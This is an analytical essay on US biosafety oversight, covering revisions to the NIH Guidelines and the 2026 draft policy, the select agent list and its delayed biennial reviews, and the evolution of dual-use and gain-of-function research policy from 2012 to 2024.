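In the edition now in force, NIH (2024) divides changes into major and minor actions. The Director decides on major actions, which include exempting a class of experiments, certifying a new host and making most other changes to the text. For these, NIH must give the public and other federal agencies a chance to comment, and must publish its final decision with responses to the comments. The Director can also choose to publish a proposed decision for at least 15 days of comment.

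NIH's Office of Science Policy handles minor actions and only has to notify the chairs of institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), the local committees that review experiments. Minor actions include adding a toxin to the controlled list and withdrawing approval from a host. NIH can therefore tighten the rules quickly in these cases, but it needs public comment to exempt a class of experiments. This difference is sensible because a mistaken restriction is usually easier to reverse than an accident.

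Researchers can also start the process. They may petition NIH for an exemption, as long as they notify their IBC, or ask NIH to set containment for an experiment the Guidelines don't cover. They must also report any new information relevant to the Guidelines. NIH can therefore learn from laboratories without waiting for a crisis, although the Guidelines set no date by which it must review them in full.

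The RAC used to advise the Director on major actions, in meetings open to the public. In August 2018, NIH proposed ending the committee's roles in biosafety and gene therapy (NIH 2018), and it did so in April 2019. NIH now both assesses the evidence and makes the decision, without the separation of roles that McCray and colleagues found in planned adaptation. The change looks like a loss, even if the old arrangement was slower.

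### Three later revisions

NIH lists 28 amendments since it reissued the Guidelines in 1994. They came unevenly, with 17 by January 2002 and then none until September 2009. The substantial ones could take a long time even after NIH had identified the problem:

| Change | Proposed | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover synthetic nucleic acids | March 2009 | March 2013 | 4 years |
| End federal review of individual gene-therapy protocols | August 2018 | April 2019 | 8 months |
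| Add rules for gene drives | August 2023 | September 2024 | Nearly 14 months |

The first change broadened an outdated definition. The Guidelines covered recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining existing molecules. By the 2000s, researchers could also build the same sequences chemically from scratch. The resulting molecules posed the same risk, but the Guidelines did not clearly cover them. NIH (2012) extended the Guidelines to molecules "created solely by synthetic means".

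By contrast, NIH reduced its oversight of gene therapy. The RAC had reviewed individual trials in public since the technique was new, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed them separately. In 2016, NIH limited the committee's reviews to exceptional cases. In 2019, after receiving 43 comments on its proposal, it stopped registering new protocols. According to Marshall University's *April 2019 Amendment of the NIH Guidelines*, NIH also renamed the committee and broadened its role to consider emerging biotechnologies. Local committees and the FDA kept their roles, but there was no longer a regular public discussion of particular trials.

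The Guidelines already covered most gene-drive organisms, because researchers make them by genetic engineering, but had no provisions specific to gene drives. The gene-drive amendment (NIH, 2024) tightened the rules by setting minimum containment and adding duties for committees and safety officers. Committees must now have access to suitable expertise, for instance in ecological risk. iGEM, a student competition, wrote its own gene-drive policy in 2016, eight years before NIH's rules took effect, but it can change its rules much more easily than a federal agency can.

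### The 2026 draft

After all three revisions, whether the Guidelines apply still depends on how a researcher made the material. A laboratory that modifies a harmless bacterium may need its committee's approval, while one that studies an unmodified pathogen may fall outside the Guidelines. NIH launched its Biosafety Modernization Initiative in September 2025 partly to address risks beyond recombinant and synthetic molecules.

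On 19 August 2026, NIH published a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes covering laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves biohazards, including natural pathogens, genetically modified cells and organisms, toxins, and prions (misfolded proteins that spread their shape to others). The definition of genetic modification would include stable changes that researchers produce by repeatedly growing a virus in new cells or by using chemicals or radiation. This avoids the problem with the EPA's old definition of genetic engineering.

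The draft leaves out modified plants and field releases. A separate government-wide policy, issued in July 2026, governs the most dangerous life sciences research.

The level of review would depend on a project's risk. Work with a novel or newly discovered agent that has no established containment level would need approval from both NIH and the IBC. The full IBC would review most work with dangerous pathogens. For specified lower-risk work, such as experiments with well-characterised cell lines, the committee could let one member or a small group decide. The reviewer could refer a case to the full committee and would have to report every approval to it. The current Guidelines don't allow such delegation.

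NIH describes this as removing red tape for low-risk research, but some researchers might face more of it. The current Guidelines exempt many routine experiments with K-12. The draft doesn't appear to carry over that list, and it requires prior approval for modified versions of microbes in the lowest risk group. One institution could decide that a routine experiment poses no potential risk to health and so falls outside the policy, but another might disagree. A short list of exempt experiments would be simpler and easier to apply consistently.

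The draft also has a useful way to relax containment case by case. An IBC that wants to use lower containment for a weakened version of a dangerous pathogen would first have to send NIH its risk assessment and supporting data. NIH would publish the determinations it approves, and IBCs could then approve the same kind of work without another federal review.

Institutions would have to give NIH a written assurance that they comply, and NIH would approve each assurance for up to four years. They would keep a current list of committee members online instead of sending NIH one every year. Project approvals would last at most three years, after which the committee would have to review the work afresh. The draft sets no expiry date for the policy itself, and it doesn't appear to contain an amendment procedure, although the Guidelines have one.

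### Making accidents visible

The current rules require institutions to report significant accidents to NIH, and the public can request the reports under freedom of information law. Under the draft, institutions would post all their incident reports online, including those too minor to send to NIH, after making any permitted redactions. NIH (2026) says institutions would have to use standard templates for incident reports and committee minutes, to make the records more consistent. NIH would also publish an annual summary to show trends.

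A new national centre would collect confidential reports of near misses. NIH could not use these reports to punish an institution unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. In laboratory safety, this would provide some of the systematic learning that Evans and colleagues found missing. It would also improve the evidence for any later loosening of the rules, because a clean record is stronger evidence of safety when people have good reasons to report problems.

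Public reports could discourage institutions from reporting, since one that reports honestly may look more dangerous than one that doesn't. Campus safety professionals told NIH at a meeting before the draft came out that anonymous reporting would encourage people to come forward (NIH, 2026). The confidential centre partly meets that concern, but only for institutions that choose to use it.

### Risk groups in a separate document

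The Guidelines classify pathogens into four risk groups. Group 1 agents don't cause disease in healthy adults, while group 4 agents are likely to cause serious or fatal disease for which treatments or vaccines are not usually available. The list of agents is now an appendix to the rules. NIH proposes to move it into supporting material, along with detailed advice on gene drives and some of the requirements for dangerous influenza viruses.

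A good reason to keep details that change quickly in an annex is that knowledge of a new virus can change within months, and NIH shouldn't have to reopen the whole policy to reclassify the virus. But the gain in speed may be small for risk groups, because revising the list is already a minor action that needs no public comment.

The virus that causes COVID-19 shows how this has worked. According to Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), NIH followed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2020 and advised laboratories to treat the virus as a group 3 agent. In December 2024 it issued new guidance on the virus's group, again to match the CDC. The informal route allowed a quick first decision, but the update took more than four years. Guidance in a separate document can change quickly, but only if someone decides to update it. The main federal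 biosafety manual, which the draft would make the primary handbook for risk assessment, is also a separate document, and its fifth and sixth editions came out about a decade apart.

The loss of scrutiny could be more serious, because the list would still determine who reviews a project. Under the draft, the full committee must approve work with an unmodified group 3 pathogen, but one member can approve work with an unmodified group 2 pathogen. If NIH moved an agent from group 3 to group 2, it would weaken review of that work across the country without changing the policy's text. NIH can already do this to some extent, but the consequences would be greater because the new policy would cover unmodified pathogens and permit delegated review.

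NIH could keep most of the speed of changing the annex and restore some of the scrutiny by adopting a few rules. It could publish each change with a date and its reasons, keep old versions online, and let urgent changes take effect at once with public comment afterwards. It could also require comment before any move to a lower risk group. The draft makes NIH responsible for revising classifications, with other agencies where applicable, but includes none of these rules.

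NIH has not decided whether to keep relying on risk groups. In its request for comments, the agency asks whether they are still a useful starting point, particularly for modified agents, or whether committees should rely instead on the manual's biosafety levels, which describe laboratories and precautions. ABSA International (2026), the association of biosafety professionals, had urged NIH in March to keep the groups because people around the world understand them. Its members were less united. One survey respondent wanted the groups to be "one input and not the backbone" of an assessment, and another proposed a national online tool that would set a compulsory minimum biosafety level from an agent's properties, so that scientists and managers could not negotiate it down. Such a tool would make decisions more repeatable, but any error in it would affect every laboratory.

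### What people told NIH

Comments on the draft closed on 19 October 2026. NIH said it might post them online but does not appear to have done so by early December, so the clearest public evidence of what institutions want predates the draft. NIH received more than two hundred comments at that earlier stage, including those from six regional listening sessions, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page.

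Some of the people who would have to apply the wider scope supported it. Members of the University of Chicago's biosafety committee told NIH in February that covering natural pathogens and prions made sense on grounds of risk (NIH 2026). ABSA also supported basing the policy on risk rather than technique, and asked for a way to review it promptly as science changes. The draft largely adopts the risk-based approach but doesn't appear to include a way to review the policy promptly.

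When NIH (2026) met members of the American Society for Microbiology, some thought that non-medical plant research fell outside the responsibility of biosafety committees. Others feared a gap in oversight for plant work that needs no permit from the Department of Agriculture. NIH sided with the first group, so institutions that want to review such work will have to do so under their own rules.

The campaign group Biosafety Now asked for the policy to become law and apply to everyone, according to NIH (2026). The draft remains a condition of funding. It would cover all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project, but a company with no NIH money could ignore it. Congress could close that gap with a statute, though a statute would probably be harder to update than a funding condition. Lingenfelter (2026) raised the same problem after the draft appeared,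 asking in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* whether similar biological risks receive similar oversight wherever the research takes place.

Cost may be the most immediate difficulty. Campus safety staff warned that small institutions would struggle with a wider scope, and ABSA asked for realistic deadlines and training before any new rules took effect. The draft allows six months after the final policy is published. NIH (2026) said in June slides that it planned to publish the policy in autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have done so by early December, so the existing Guidelines remain in force.

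## The US list of select agents and its two-yearly review

NIH has no deadline for revising its Guidelines, but a 2002 bioterrorism law requires the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to review and republish its list of select agents (dangerous pathogens and toxins) at least every two years. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) keeps a list of threats to animals and plants, and the two departments jointly regulate agents that appear on both.

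The list dates from 1996, when Congress was worried about how easily people could obtain pathogens. Congress tightened the controls after someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail in 2001. According to *Trimming tiers* (2025), a study from Georgetown University, the list had 46 agents and toxins in 1996, 79 by 2008 and 66 after officials shortened it in 2012.

### What listing requires of a laboratory

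A laboratory that wants to possess, use or transfer a select agent must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs with USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). The laboratory must name a responsible official, write security and containment plans, and report any theft, loss or release. Inspectors check compliance, and the program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026). Anyone who holds a listed agent without registering may face civil or criminal penalties. Diagnostic laboratories are exempt if they secure, destroy and report positive samples, and the rules do not cover small quantities of toxins.

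Since 2012, officials have placed the agents they consider most dangerous in a separate group called Tier 1. Laboratories that hold them must vet staff before giving them access, limit how many people have it, install extra barriers and intrusion alarms, and brief staff every year on insider threats. The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 institutions on its register in 2024, 52% of them for Tier 1 agents.

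Complying with the select agent rules is expensive. When the CDC posted its rules under the new law, Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported an official estimate that more than 1,500 institutions would each have to spend between $23,400 and $730,400 the following year.

### One review from start to finish

The latest completed review opened for public comment on 17 March 2020. The CDC asked whether to remove eight agents, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect animals, and whether to add four hantaviruses. It received 335 comments, and 325 of them supported removing at least one *Brucella* species. A committee of experts from across the government discussed the comments at seven meetings, the last in December 2020. The CDC published a proposed rule more than three years later, in January 2024, and received 44 comments on it. The final rule appeared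 in the Federal Register (2024) on 17 December.

The 2002 law requires HHS to consider an agent's effect on human health, how contagious it is, and whether treatments and vaccines work. HHS may add other criteria, such as the needs of children and other vulnerable people. The CDC turned these into 15 narrower criteria, including the case fatality rate (the share of patients who die) and the burden on the health care system.

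The three *Brucella* species came off the list because they rarely kill people or spread from person to person, and antibiotics work against them. Commenters also argued that the rules had held back research on livestock vaccines and tests. A few wanted to keep the bacteria on the list. One pointed out that clinical laboratories report more laboratory infections from *Brucella* than from anything else, and feared that hospitals would stop reporting exposures. The CDC agreed in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) that a small dose can infect someone, but gave more weight to the low death rate.

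It is hard to know how much weight the CDC gives public comments. Nine of the ten people who commented on moving Nipah virus to Tier 1 opposed it, but the CDC went ahead because the virus can spread between people and kills an estimated 40% to 100% of patients. Yet when it removed *Brucella* from the list, it cited "strong and unanimous support" as a reason.

In its review, the CDC concluded that the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin don't meet the standard for Tier 1, but it kept them there. The toxin itself was staying in Tier 1, and laboratories had warned that separate rules for the organism and its toxin would be confusing. The CDC also expected that separate rules would make compliance hard to check.

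### A two-year deadline and an eight-year gap

The CDC issued *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) to put the 2002 law into effect, and introduced Tier 1 in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012). None of the final rules since 2005 came within two years of the one before:

| Final rule | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|
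| March 2005 | – |
| 2008 | More than 3 years |
| October 2012 | About 4 years |
| January 2017 | More than 4 years |
| December 2024 | Nearly 8 years |

USDA seems to count differently. It wrote in its rule in the Federal Register (2024) that it had "initiated" the latest review within two years of completing the previous one. This is a generous reading, because the duty is to review and republish the list, not just to start a review. The public notice came more than three years after the January 2017 rule, so any earlier start must have been internal to the government.

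The procedure is also too slow for the deadline. For the 2012 revision, USDA published its first notice in July 2010, its proposal in October 2011 and its final rule in October 2012, as APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2012) records. That took 26 months, even with a presidential order to act. At that pace, agencies doing full rule-making every two years would have to start each review before finishing the last. A dated notice of "no change" would be much quicker. HHS does not appear to have issued a newer list by early December 2026, and two years will have passed on the 17th.

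Additions have sometimes been slow too. SARS caused an international epidemic in 2003, but the eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* gave laboratories until December 2012 to declare that they held the virus. By contrast, the CDC listed certain laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses in November 2021, less than two years after the pandemic began, and published the final rule explaining its decision in March 2023. The government can add agents quickly when it is alarmed, but the scheduled review has not led it to do so at other times.

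### Scoring the pathogens

In earlier reviews, experts ranked the agents using their own judgement. Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues, most of them from federal agencies and a national laboratory, tried to make this more systematic in *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* (2022). Multi-criteria decision analysis involves scoring each option on several criteria, weighting the criteria by importance, and adding up the results.

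The researchers used 15 criteria based on the law and the CDC's regulations, and applied them to 73 pathogens, about half of them on the HHS list. They scored each pathogen from 0 (least concern) to 10 on every criterion, with written definitions for the even numbers. They first based the scores on published studies, then asked specialists in each pathogen to check the evidence and the scores. The resulting fact sheets let a later reviewer see where a score came from, which RAND's form doesn't guarantee.

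To set the weights, 13 experts ranked the criteria by importance. Ten put the case fatality rate first, but its average rank was only 2.8, so the other three must have placed it around ninth on average. Since the experts could not agree on an order, they sorted the criteria into three groups, which the researchers weighted 3, 2 and 1.

A small example with two invented agents and one criterion from each group shows the arithmetic:

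| Criterion | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case fatality rate | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Burden on health care | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Long-term effects | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Agent A scores (3 × 8) + (2 × 4) + (1 × 2) = 34, and agent B scores 12 + 16 + 8 = 36. The maximum is 60, so A gets 0.57 and B gets 0.60. If the weight for case fatality rises from 3 to 5, the maximum becomes 80, and A gets 0.63 and B gets 0.55. The change in weight alone reverses their ranking, and with a cut-off of 0.56 it would also remove B from the list.

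The real method gives each pathogen two total scores, one for how feasible an attack would be and one for how bad the consequences would be. A pathogen has to pass a cut-off on both to be a candidate for the list.

In sums like these, as in RAND's averages, high scores on some criteria can outweigh a low score that ought to be decisive. An organism that doesn't infect people shouldn't qualify just because it is easy to grow. Pillai and colleagues guarded against this by inventing four extreme agents that clearly didn't belong on the list and rejecting any set of weights that let one in. They also built a separate decision tree in which a low score on a single criterion can rule a pathogen out.

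### How stable the results were

The team then varied the weights at random across thousands of combinations, with the top group of criteria counting up to 100 times as much as the bottom one. With the criteria split into groups of five, four and six, 20 agents qualified under every combination and six more under at least 45% of them. Only two others ever qualified. For most pathogens, therefore, the choice of weights did not change whether they qualified.

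The borderline cases were less stable. When the researchers split the criteria into groups of three, three and nine instead, the share of combinations in which the SARS virus qualified fell from 60% to 7%. For H5N1 bird flu, the share rose from zero to 67%. Pillai and colleagues call the classification robust, which is true for most of the 73. But a review committee mainly needs help with borderline agents, and the classification of some of those depended on how the researchers grouped the criteria.

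With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the method placed all but eight of the listed pathogens inside the candidate region and every unlisted pathogen outside it. The decision tree excluded the same eight. These were the eight that the CDC had asked about removing in 2020.

This match shows that the method can reproduce officials' judgement, which is useful, but it is hardly evidence that their judgement is right. The scores formed a continuum with no natural gap, and the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing where the listed agents fell. The programme had also picked the specialists who checked the fact sheets. The team did not have two groups score the same pathogens independently. In a related study of plant diseases, *Application of multi-criteria decision analysis techniques and decision support framework*, experts discussed the scores until they agreed, so there is no record of how much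 their independent scores would have differed.

In the end, the CDC removed only the three *Brucella* species. It kept the botulinum-producing bacteria because of their toxin. For the other four, the CDC cited the public comments and the legal criteria but didn't explain how it had applied them to each agent. The Federal Select Agent Program lists the scoring research among its publications, so it could easily print the scores beside its decisions and explain any differences. That would make the review much more transparent, although the program might have to withhold some details about how an attack could work.

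### Clear rules for known organisms

The main advantage of a list is that both a laboratory and an inspector can check it. They don't have to interpret the word "directly", as practitioners feared they would under the 2024 dual-use policy. The rules also apply to everyone who holds a listed agent, including companies that receive no federal money. Apart from this programme, the United States has no overarching laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024).

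Even so, laboratories don't always know what they have. The CDC has counted at least 100 reports of people finding select agents that their institutions weren't registered to hold. Many of these agents were left over from the work of former staff, and some had obsolete names on their labels. Tests can also leave a sample's status unclear. The programme regulates one of the two main variants of monkeypox virus, but standard tests couldn't tell them apart during the 2022 outbreak, so it treated samples of unknown type as select agents. The 2024 rule partly addresses the problem of outdated names by directing readers to a website for current virus names, which the programme can update without a new rule.

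A more basic weakness of a list of named agents is that the danger may lie in what a pathogen can do, in a stretch of genetic sequence, or in something new that a laboratory has made. The Federation of American Scientists describes a "streetlight effect", in which officials look for danger where their existing tools make it easiest to see. Listing SARS hybrids partly addresses this, because a list can describe a type of construct, but only after someone has thought of it. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen sequences instead. Earlier dual-use policies used the select agent list as a trigger for oversight, so they had the same gaps, but the US policy on high-risk research issued in 2026 moves away from lists.

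One commenter told the CDC to replace the list with a tiered programme based on risk. The CDC replied that the law requires a list, though it might consider more tiers at the next review. Another commenter asked for the list to cover more of the genetic material from which someone could build a select agent. The CDC accepted that building agents this way is becoming easier and promised to study the risks. Congress would have to change the law before the CDC could drop the list, but the CDC can already broaden what the list covers.

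Removing an agent from the list is harder than it needs to be. *Trimming tiers* reports that the government has never published criteria for removal. Tier 1 has changed only twice since 2012, both times through additions. The study's phrase "regulatory one-way street" fits Tier 1 well but is too strong for the list as a whole, which shrank in 2012 and lost five agents in 2024. The study proposes setting goals in advance, such as an effective vaccine or treatment, that would prompt officials to reconsider an agent. The US endangered species list similarly uses the same published criteria for listing and removal.

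The study also argues that strict rules can make the public less safe by discouraging research on the diseases that worry the government. This is plausible, and APHIS (2024) expects its removals to speed up work on vaccines and diagnostics. But nobody has a good measure of how much security the rules provide, so it is hard to say whether the lost research outweighs that security.

There is a reasonable case for changing the list slowly, since laboratories have to buy equipment, train staff and plan experiments around it. Scientists who opposed listing hantaviruses warned that new requirements would delay research and cost money. In its 2024 proposal, the CDC gave "clarity and stability" as a reason for turning existing policies into regulations. Innovators also lose time, money and public trust when they have to stop unexpectedly, according to the National Security Commission on Emerging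 Biotechnology's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*. These are good reasons to change the list rarely, but they don't justify reviewing it late. Laboratories working with *Brucella* waited nearly five years to learn whether they would still need the required security.

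## US dual-use research policy, 2004 to 2024

The select agent rules control who may hold a dangerous pathogen, but they do much less to control what researchers discover with it or publish. According to *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, scholars and journalists had been debating this problem since at least 2001, the year of the mousepox experiment, but the US government issued its first policy on DURC only in 2012.

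### An advisory board without a policy

Accounts of US dual-use research policy usually start with *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report from the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies. As Gillum and colleagues recount, it described how legitimate research could help an attacker and recommended ways to review "experiments of concern". The committee behind the report named seven kinds, including experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, help a pathogen spread or help it escape detection. The committee described them by what an experiment might produce, whatever the organism, and so in effect proposed a risk-based trigger for review.

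The committee also wanted a national board to advise on dual-use research, and in 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which NIH administers. The board can only give advice. Under its original charter, institutions could ask it for help assessing new or especially complex experiments, but *Trust, but Verify* (Snyder, Wentzel and colleagues, 2025) reports that this hardly ever happened. The board advised on only a handful of projects, and each time the researchers had already done the work and were waiting to publish.

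In 2007 the board proposed a framework for overseeing dual-use research, including a definition of DURC that the government later adapted. The government issued its own policy nearly five years later.

### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

In 2011 two NIH-funded groups, one at the University of Wisconsin and one at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, wanted to publish studies of H5N1 bird flu. They had found that altered forms of the virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a model for human respiratory disease. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), but almost all of them had caught it from birds. The new studies suggested that the virus might be able to start a pandemic.

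Supporters of publication argued that health agencies could watch for the same changes in wild viruses. Opponents feared that someone would repeat the work to cause harm, or that a laboratory would release the virus by accident. The government asked the NSABB for advice, and in December 2011 the board recommended publishing the main conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

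The researchers then revised their papers, and the board met to review them on 29 and 30 March 2012, as NIH announced at the time. It now supported publishing both, voting unanimously for the Wisconsin paper and 12 to 6 for the Dutch one. The board judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and it had heard new evidence that the findings could improve surveillance. The health secretary agreed on 20 April, according to NIH's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*, and both papers appeared later that year.

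The board had therefore given opposite advice on much the same research within about four months. The papers and the evidence had changed in the meantime, so the reversal does not cleanly test whether the board's judgments were repeatable. The vote on the Dutch paper is better evidence, because eighteen experts split two to one after reading the same manuscript and hearing the same briefings.

Both decisions also came late, after the experiments were over and many people had heard about them. By then, the board could only choose how much to publish. An on-call adviser might have raised the problem while the researchers were still planning the work. But Snyder and colleagues report that the government removed that role from the board's charter after the controversy.

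### Fifteen agents and seven outcomes

The government issued its first DURC policy on 29 March 2012, the day the board's meeting began. The document, *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012), is four pages long and applies to research that federal agencies fund or conduct. Agencies had to look for projects that involved at least one of 15 agents and toxins, among them anthrax, plague, Ebola, smallpox and highly pathogenic bird flu. All 15 were already select agents. The project also had to be likely to have at least one of seven outcomes:

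- making the agent or toxin more harmful
- undermining immunity or vaccination against it without a clinical or agricultural reason
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it affects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- producing or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent on the list

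If a project met both tests, the agency decided whether it also met the definition of DURC, meaning that someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat. If it did, the agency assessed the risks and benefits and worked with the researchers on a plan to reduce the risk. The plan could include changing the experiment, adding safety or security measures, checking whether existing drugs and vaccines would work against the resulting agent or toxin, or agreeing on how to publish. If these measures were not enough, the agency could classify the work, stop funding it, or ask the researchers to remove details from their papers.

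The policy's trigger was a compromise between a list of agents and a judgement about an experiment's outcome. A researcher could check the list in a minute, and most biologists would never need to go further. But research had to meet both tests, so an experiment that made an unlisted virus far more transmissible fell outside the policy, even though officials were worried about that very outcome. The list contained no coronaviruses, not even the one that causes SARS. The 2004 committee's approach would have covered such work because it classified experiments by their outcome.

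The government promised to update the policy "as needed" after talking to scientists, security officials and foreign partners. It set no date.

### Review inside institutions

Under the 2012 policy, federal agencies reviewed projects for dual use research of concern (DURC). Officials also wanted universities to look for it, since universities know their own laboratories best. In February 2013 the White House science office published a draft policy for institutions. The final version came out in September 2014 and took effect a year later.

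The White House announcement, *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise*, cited a recent series of laboratory incidents. These may have added urgency, but the policy did not originate with them. In June 2012, an NIH official was already telling university administrators about plans for institutional oversight (Patterson, 2012, *Dual Use Research of Concern*).

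The U.S. Government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) kept the same 15 agents and seven outcomes. Researchers who used a listed agent had to consider whether any of the outcomes was likely and refer the work to an institutional review entity (IRE) with at least five members. If the IRE decided that a project was dual use research of concern, the institution had 90 days to send its funding agency a draft plan for reducing the risk, and the agency had 60 days to approve it. The research was not supposed to go ahead without an approved plan, so a project could wait five months even if everyone met their deadlines. The IRE had to review each plan at least once a year.

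If an institution received federal funding for life sciences, the policy required review of its projects with listed agents, even privately funded ones. Companies without such funding were exempt, though the government encouraged them to set up their own checks.

When officials asked the public whether to widen the scope, 11 of the 18 comments favored keeping or narrowing it and seven favored expanding it, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014). One commenter suggested dropping the list of agents and reviewing any research likely to have one of the seven outcomes. Eight commenters warned that a wider scope would harm research, but an institution that already reviewed all its recombinant DNA and higher-containment laboratory work expected no extra burden.

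The science office kept the narrow scope because this kind of review would be new to many institutions, and it promised to reconsider once they had some experience. That was a reasonable start, but the promise had no deadline, and the list of agents stayed the same until the government replaced both policies on paper in 2024. The 2014 policy included the principle that officials should periodically evaluate such oversight for its effectiveness and impact on research. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology later found that the government did not routinely evaluate whether its biosecurity tools worked.

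### The funding pause and P3CO

In October 2014, less than a month after publishing the institutional policy, the government stopped funding research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The H5N1 argument had never been settled, and accidents that summer had revived it. In June, CDC staff had sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing they were dead. In July, FDA researchers had found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room.

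The pause affected 21 projects, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The government halted research on two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, even though its new policy did not require institutions to review such research.

During the pause, the NSABB studied the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. It concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of this research was risky enough to need more oversight, and recommended an extra review before anyone funded it. In January 2017 the White House issued guidance to agencies on designing such a review, which it called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). HHS published its own P3CO framework that December. HHS was the only department to do so and the only one to report funding this type of research, according to the Congressional Research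 Service.

The HHS framework applies to proposals that officials "reasonably" anticipate will create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, and it has no list of pathogens. A potential pandemic pathogen is one that is likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It counts as enhanced if someone has made it more transmissible or more virulent. The framework excludes surveillance, vaccine production and pathogens found in nature.

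The agency that wants to fund a proposal screens it first. If the agency thinks the framework applies, it refers the proposal to a group of officials from across HHS, who consider eight criteria. For example, the pathogen must be a credible source of a future pandemic, the potential benefits must justify the risks, and there must be no safer method that would answer the question equally well. The laboratory must also be able to do the work safely and respond to accidents. The group then makes a recommendation, which the funding agency may reject.

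Two influenza projects that NIH first funded in 2013 show how long the process could take. The pause halted both projects in 2014, and they could continue only after HHS reviewed them in 2018, more than three years later.

The definition also left room for dispute about which viruses it covered. NIH funded the EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit research group, to study bat coronaviruses, including viruses with parts from more than one source. NIH officials told GAO that the framework did not apply because nobody had shown that the bat viruses could infect people, and because they didn't expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to people. Critics argued that the project should have had the extra review. If the framework covers only viruses already known to threaten people, it can miss experiments that make a harmless virus dangerous.

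### Two categories in one policy

The COVID-19 pandemic and the debate over its origin renewed public attention to dual-use research. HHS had asked the NSABB in January 2020 to review the policies again, and revised the request in 2022. The board concluded in 2023 that the definitions were too narrow. They focused on pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, so other research that could produce a pandemic pathogen might escape review.

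In May 2024 the White House replaced the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017 with a single policy that divided research into two categories. Category 1 was DURC, with a much longer list of agents that included every select agent. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. For Category 2, the policy lowered the threshold from serious illness to "moderate to severe disease" and included experiments that help a pathogen get past existing immunity. It also defined an enhanced pathogen by the result of the experiment, "regardless of its progenitor agent", so starting with a harmless virus would no longer be enough to avoid review, which had been the gap in the EcoHealth case.

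| Policy | Trigger | Reviewer | Scope | Review clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | One of 15 agents and one of seven outcomes | Funding agency | Research that federal agencies fund or conduct | Update "as needed" |
| 2014 | The same | Institution, then funding agency | All such work at institutions with federal life sciences money | Update "as needed", and reconsider the scope |
| 2017 (HHS) | Likely to involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Funding agency, then HHS group | Proposals for HHS funding | Periodic review, according to officials |
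| 2024 | Category 1: a longer list and a risky outcome. Category 2: enhanced pandemic potential | Institution and funding agency, plus the department for category 2 | Federally funded research | Withdrawn before any review |

In May 2025, just as the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered its replacement.

Each revision took longer than the last. The first policy appeared about three months after the NSABB's original advice on the H5N1 papers. The institutional policy took 19 months from draft to final text. HHS produced its framework 38 months after the funding pause began, and the 2024 policy came more than four years after HHS's 2020 request to the NSABB. These comparisons are rough, since a pandemic interrupted the last revision and the first involved no formal public comment. The early policies were also easier to write because they covered so little.

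### Four projects under P3CO

By September 2022, HHS had reviewed only three proposals under P3CO, all from one NIH institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that the total had reached four by July 2025. Researchers changed three of the four projects or removed parts of them to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the other.

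Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* that such research is not quite as rare as the low total might suggest. They cite a survey of biosafety and biosecurity professionals in which 53 of the 368 respondents at federally funded institutions, or 14%, said their workplace did research that might generate an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. They accept that this figure is probably too high, because some respondents worked at the same institution and others may have misunderstood the term.

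Even so, some projects probably escaped review, though the survey doesn't establish how many. If each of the 53 answers referred to one project, HHS could have missed none only if at least 49 of the answers were mistaken, duplicates or about work that HHS didn't fund. The 53 also exclude any projects at institutions that the survey didn't reach.

One reason may be the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which determines whether an agency refers a proposal. In 2023 GAO found that HHS had never set a standard for it. One expert told the auditors that some readers might take it to mean "more likely than not", while others might require certainty. If a proposed experiment had a 60% chance of producing an enhanced pathogen, the first group would refer it and the second would not, even if they agreed about the science. If the chance were 10%, neither group would refer it, although a 10% chance of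 creating a pandemic virus surely warrants further review.

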